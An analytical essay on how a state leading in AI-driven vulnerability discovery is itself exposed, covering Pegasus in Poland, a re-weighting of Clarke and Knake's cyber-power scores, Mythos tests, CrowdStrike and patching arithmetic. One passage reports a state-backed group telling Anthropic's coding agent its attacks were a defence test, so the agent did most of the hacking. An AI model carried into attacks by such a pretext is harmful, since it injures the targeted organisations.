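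A government that uses its lead at home, against journalists and opposition politicians, faces targets who can't retaliate like a foreign state and who rarely have a security team. In 2019, someone used the spyware Pegasus to repeatedly hack the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the Polish opposition's election campaign. Poland's justice minister said in 2024 that the authorities had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The governing party won the 2019 election, though nobody can say how many votes the spying changed. It lost power in 2023, so the spying did not keep it in office permanently.

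A government with its own supply of exploits wouldn't need to buy spyware from a company that might cut it off. It could also watch many more people if AI read their messages. If it used what it learned to take control of the courts, the election authority or the press, its power could long outlast the exploits. To do this, it would need a lead only over the people it targets, not over foreign rivals, and that lead could last for years. Polish courts approved much of the Pegasus surveillance, reportedly without knowing what the software could do. Judicial approval is therefore a weak safeguard unless judges learn which tool the authorities plan to use and can check afterwards what it collected.

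## Counting a leading state's own exposure

A government that uses its lead in finding software flaws to attack a foreign rival should expect the rival to hit back. The states with the best hackers and AI companies also tend to run more of their banks, hospitals and power stations on software, which gives a rival more targets. The leader may therefore lose more in an exchange of attacks, even if it is the more capable attacker.

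In 2011, Richard Clarke, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, said he would warn a president against attacking other countries because so many of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could retaliate against America's poorly protected networks (Associated Press, 2011).

### How strengths become weaknesses

*Strengths Become Vulnerabilities* (2018), by Jack Goldsmith and Stuart Russell, develops the argument in more detail. Goldsmith is a law professor at Harvard, and Russell was a British government official, not the AI researcher of the same name. They focus on what they call soft operations, such as spying, publishing stolen emails, ransomware, and flooding a website with traffic until it fails. These operations are cheap, and international law doesn't let the victim respond with military force.

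Their starkest comparison is with North Korea, which has so few computers to disrupt and so little digital information to steal that even the best American hackers can do little to it. But North Korea's hackers have plenty of American targets. Their attack on Sony cost the company up to $35 million, and in 2016 a spelling mistake reportedly stopped them from stealing $1 billion held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

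Other American strengths cause similar problems. American companies had more secrets worth stealing than Chinese companies did, at least in 2018. The United States also has few state-owned companies, so if it stole a Chinese firm's payment technology, it would have no fair way to decide which American firm should get it. It admits its losses more openly than its rivals do and often responds weakly, which Goldsmith and Russell think encourages more attacks.

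Fear of retaliation has affected at least one US decision. In 2012, Iran flooded American banks' websites with traffic, and the National Security Council prepared to attack the hackers. According to James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, the US government dropped the plan after Treasury Secretary Tim Geithner argued that the banks could not withstand Iran's response. The government may also have wanted to protect the upcoming nuclear negotiations.

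Goldsmith and Russell do not claim that America's digital dependence does it more harm than good. They also allow that, on an optimistic view, the United States and many other countries might be about equally dependent, which would make the problem less severe. Equal dependence seems more plausible for China now than in 2018, since so much of daily life in Chinese cities relies on phone payments. Fear of retaliation also does not always prevent an attack. In 2019, The New York Times reported that US Cyber Command had attacked an Iranian database used for planning attacks on oil tankers, and no major disruption in the United States is publicly known to have followed.

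### Clarke and Knake's score

In their 2010 book *Cyber War*, Clarke and Robert Knake scored five countries on offense, defense and dependence on computer networks, and added up the points. Countries that depended less on networks got more points for dependence, so that score is labeled "low dependence" in the table.

| Country | Offense | Defense | Low dependence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 2 | 7 | 9 | 18 |
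| Russia | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| China | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Iran | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| United States | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

In Clarke's ranking, the United States has the highest score for offense but the lowest total. Foreign Policy's *Cyber Fail* says he ranks it fourth, but the book's figures put it fifth, one point behind Iran. The article also reports that Keith Alexander, then head of US Cyber Command, rated American defenses 3 out of 10. Replacing the book's defense score of 1 with his 3 would give the United States 13 points and move it up to fourth.

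Adding the points gives all three qualities equal weight, and the book's ranking depends heavily on that choice. The next table recalculates the totals with other weights.

| Country | Equal weights | Offense counts double | Offense counts triple | Offense counts seven times | Dependence left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | **18** | 20 | 22 | 30 | 9 |
| Russia | 16 | **23** | **30** | 58 | **11** |
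| China | 15 | 20 | 25 | 45 | **11** |
| Iran | 12 | 16 | 20 | 36 | 7 |
| United States | 11 | 19 | 27 | **59** | 9 |

North Korea loses first place to Russia once offense counts more than 1.4 times as much as each of the other two qualities. The United States passes North Korea at a weight of about 2.2 but takes first place only above 6. If dependence is left out, North Korea and the United States tie.

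The book's most surprising result, that North Korea ranks above the United States, depends more on the choice of weights than on small scoring errors. With equal weights, North Korea would still finish above the United States even if every score were wrong by one point in either direction, though Russia, China and Iran could change places.

A deeper problem is that adding the points together mixes a country's power to harm others with its safety from harm, so enough safety can make up for having no power at all. A country with no computers would rank as the world's leading cyber power with 20 points: 0 for offense, 10 for low dependence and arguably 10 for defense, since it has nothing to break into.

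North Korea's score may also count the same advantage, its low internet use, twice. In early 2022, Wired reported that one American hacker had repeatedly knocked much of North Korea's internet offline from home, in revenge for a North Korean attempt to hack him. That is hard to reconcile with a defense score of 7. The attack did little harm because hardly any North Koreans use the internet, but the dependence score already accounts for that.

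Later rankings reach very different results. A 2021 report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies placed only the United States in its top tier and put North Korea in the lowest of three, although experts told NK News that this underestimated its hackers. According to TRT World, the report treated America's "unrivalled" partnership between business, government and universities as an important advantage. Clarke and Knake's score counts heavy use of networks only as a weakness. The security company Avertium notes in its summary that the institute's order within each tier depends on which quality matters most. Another index, described by SecureWorld, ranks the United States first for offense and fourth for defense.

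A Wired review quoted on the Berkman Klein Center's *Cyber War* page says much of the book's evidence is "easily debunked with a Google search". The score is still a useful reminder to subtract a country's exposure from its strength. It can't predict who would win a conflict or measure the size of an advantage, because nobody knows whether two points of defense are worth the same as two points of offense. It also gives the United States the same total whether its opponent is Russia, which can attack many targets at once, or a country with no hackers.

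### Current evidence of exposure

In June 2026, a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found flaws in highly sensitive government systems during tests with US intelligence agencies, some of them within hours. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* also quotes Senator Mark Warner, who had told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and attributed this claim to General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA and Cyber Command. The official, however, said that finding a flaw within hours did not mean the model could exploit it in that time.

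Nobody has published the number of flaws, their severity or how much access the model had at the start. Secret networks are usually separate from the internet, so a foreign attacker would first need a way in. The tests also give no basis for comparing countries. The same model might do just as well against Chinese or Russian government networks, in which case the result would be weak evidence of who is more exposed.

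IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) emphasises how hard old and custom-built systems are to modernise. A rival usually can't download custom code and search it for flaws, which is an advantage. But no outside users are searching it either, so the government has to find and fix every flaw itself.

Many public services have weaker protection. A 2025 report on the website The Republic of Agora attributes this to a long-standing American practice of building up government forces for use abroad while leaving most private companies and local services to protect themselves. In November 2024, the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general reported serious flaws at 97 of the 1,062 drinking-water systems it had checked from outside. Those 97 serve about 26.6 million people. In 2022, the FBI cited research that found known critical flaws in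 53% of connected medical and other devices in hospitals.

An attacker often doesn't need a new flaw to get into such places. In November 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, probably by using the manufacturer's default password. Staff switched to manual control and the water kept running.

A leading state's own AI can also help its attackers. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-backed group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group told the model that the work was a test of defences, and the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-run campaigns up to August 2026 had relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords,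 so a country that fixes those removes much of the present danger.

### What the CrowdStrike failure measured

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had failed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurance analytics company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest 500 American companies, excluding Microsoft. Researchers in California later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they could monitor, though CrowdStrike disputed their study.

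Microsoft said the failure hit less than 1% of all Windows machines. A count of vulnerable computers is therefore a poor measure of exposure, because so much can depend on a few of them. A hospital, for example, might store its patients' records on a single server.

The failure barely affected China, where few organisations use CrowdStrike, which supports the argument that a leader and its allies can share a weakness that their rival doesn't have. About 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were running again within a week. An attacker could do worse than this accident by destroying data and backups, but would first have to take control of a trusted company's updates or break into millions of machines another way.

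### What dependence gives back

A rich digital economy has more to protect, but it also has the money, engineers and software companies to protect it. On Conversations with Bill Kristol (2018), Goldsmith reported other people's speculation that AI might one day let defenders find and patch flaws much more efficiently. Project Glasswing's first partners, all of them American, have since begun using AI this way.

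Fast updates can offset much of the disadvantage of having more machines. A simple measure is

exposure to a known flaw = machines with the flaw × average days until they have the fix

Suppose a leader has ten times as many machines as its rival but takes 10 days on average to install a fix, while the rival takes 60. The leader's exposure, counted as machines multiplied by days unpatched, is then only about 1.7 times the rival's. But if 1% of the leader's machines, such as old scanners and water pumps, never get the fix, they raise its exposure over the first year by about a third.

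A leading state can also use its best model on its own systems first. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* reports that the NSA used Mythos to check its own networks as well as Microsoft's software. By July, CISA was searching government code with it, according to iTnews' *US cyber agency using Mythos to audit government code* (2026). How much this helps depends on how quickly the agencies fix the flaws they find, and neither has published how long its fixes take.

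Governments can waste some of this advantage. When the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, American defenders lost access too. More than 100 security specialists protested in a letter that the restriction might help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

Low dependence also has drawbacks for a poor state. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that North Korea has no global technology companies and can't supply electricity to the whole country. It therefore has few people and machines to search for flaws on a large scale. It can still profit from other countries' dependence. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. That is a lot of money for North Korea, but the theft did not stop any rival's army or government from working.

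A lack of digital targets also protects a poor state's most important projects. The Cato Institute reports that American cyber operations against North Korean missile tests failed to halt the country's weapons program. But Harvard's Belfer Center finds that power in cyberspace has increasingly gone to states that were already powerful, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that dependence on digital systems cancels out their advantages.

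### When both sides run the same software

A fix for Linux protects Chinese and Russian servers as well as American ones, but the country with more to lose gains more from it.

Suppose a flaw would let the leader do $3 billion of damage to its rival, and the rival do $10 billion of damage to the leader. Getting the flaw fixed would prevent both attacks. Even if the leader were certain to use the flaw, and valued each dollar of damage to its rival as much as avoiding a dollar of damage to itself, it should prefer the fix if the rival has more than a 30% chance of finding and using the flaw. Cyber damage rarely wins concessions, so harming a rival is probably worth less than that, which lowers the threshold. A leader that depends heavily on software therefore has a stronger reason to disclose flaws than a rival with little to lose.

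Shared software also makes it easier for an attack to spread back to the attacker's own country. Russia's NotPetya attack, for instance, reached Russian companies. Before using a self-spreading exploit, a government would need to know that its country's machines have the fix, but it can't give the fix to millions of hospitals and businesses without revealing the flaw.

### Estimating the net advantage

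A government could start with these four estimates, made separately for each rival.

- **Its own unpatched systems.** It should begin with the services that many people can't do without for a day, and count the machines that will never get another update. Testing them with the best open-weight model would show roughly what a rival can already find.
- **Speed of repair.** The useful figures are the days until nine machines in ten have a fix, and the days a hospital or water company needs to recover after losing its computers. A rehearsal gives a better estimate of recovery time than a written plan.
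- **The rival's ability to retaliate.** This includes access it may already have planted, as Volt Typhoon did in American infrastructure, and anything it can do without hacking, such as cutting off supplies or firing missiles. A rival with a weaker AI model may still have enough old flaws and stolen passwords to do serious harm.
- **Willingness to bear damage.** In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast for several days. Drivers rushed to buy petrol, many filling stations ran dry, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. A government should ask how long its public would accept such shortages for the goal it has in mind, and whether the rival's leaders have to care what their own public thinks.
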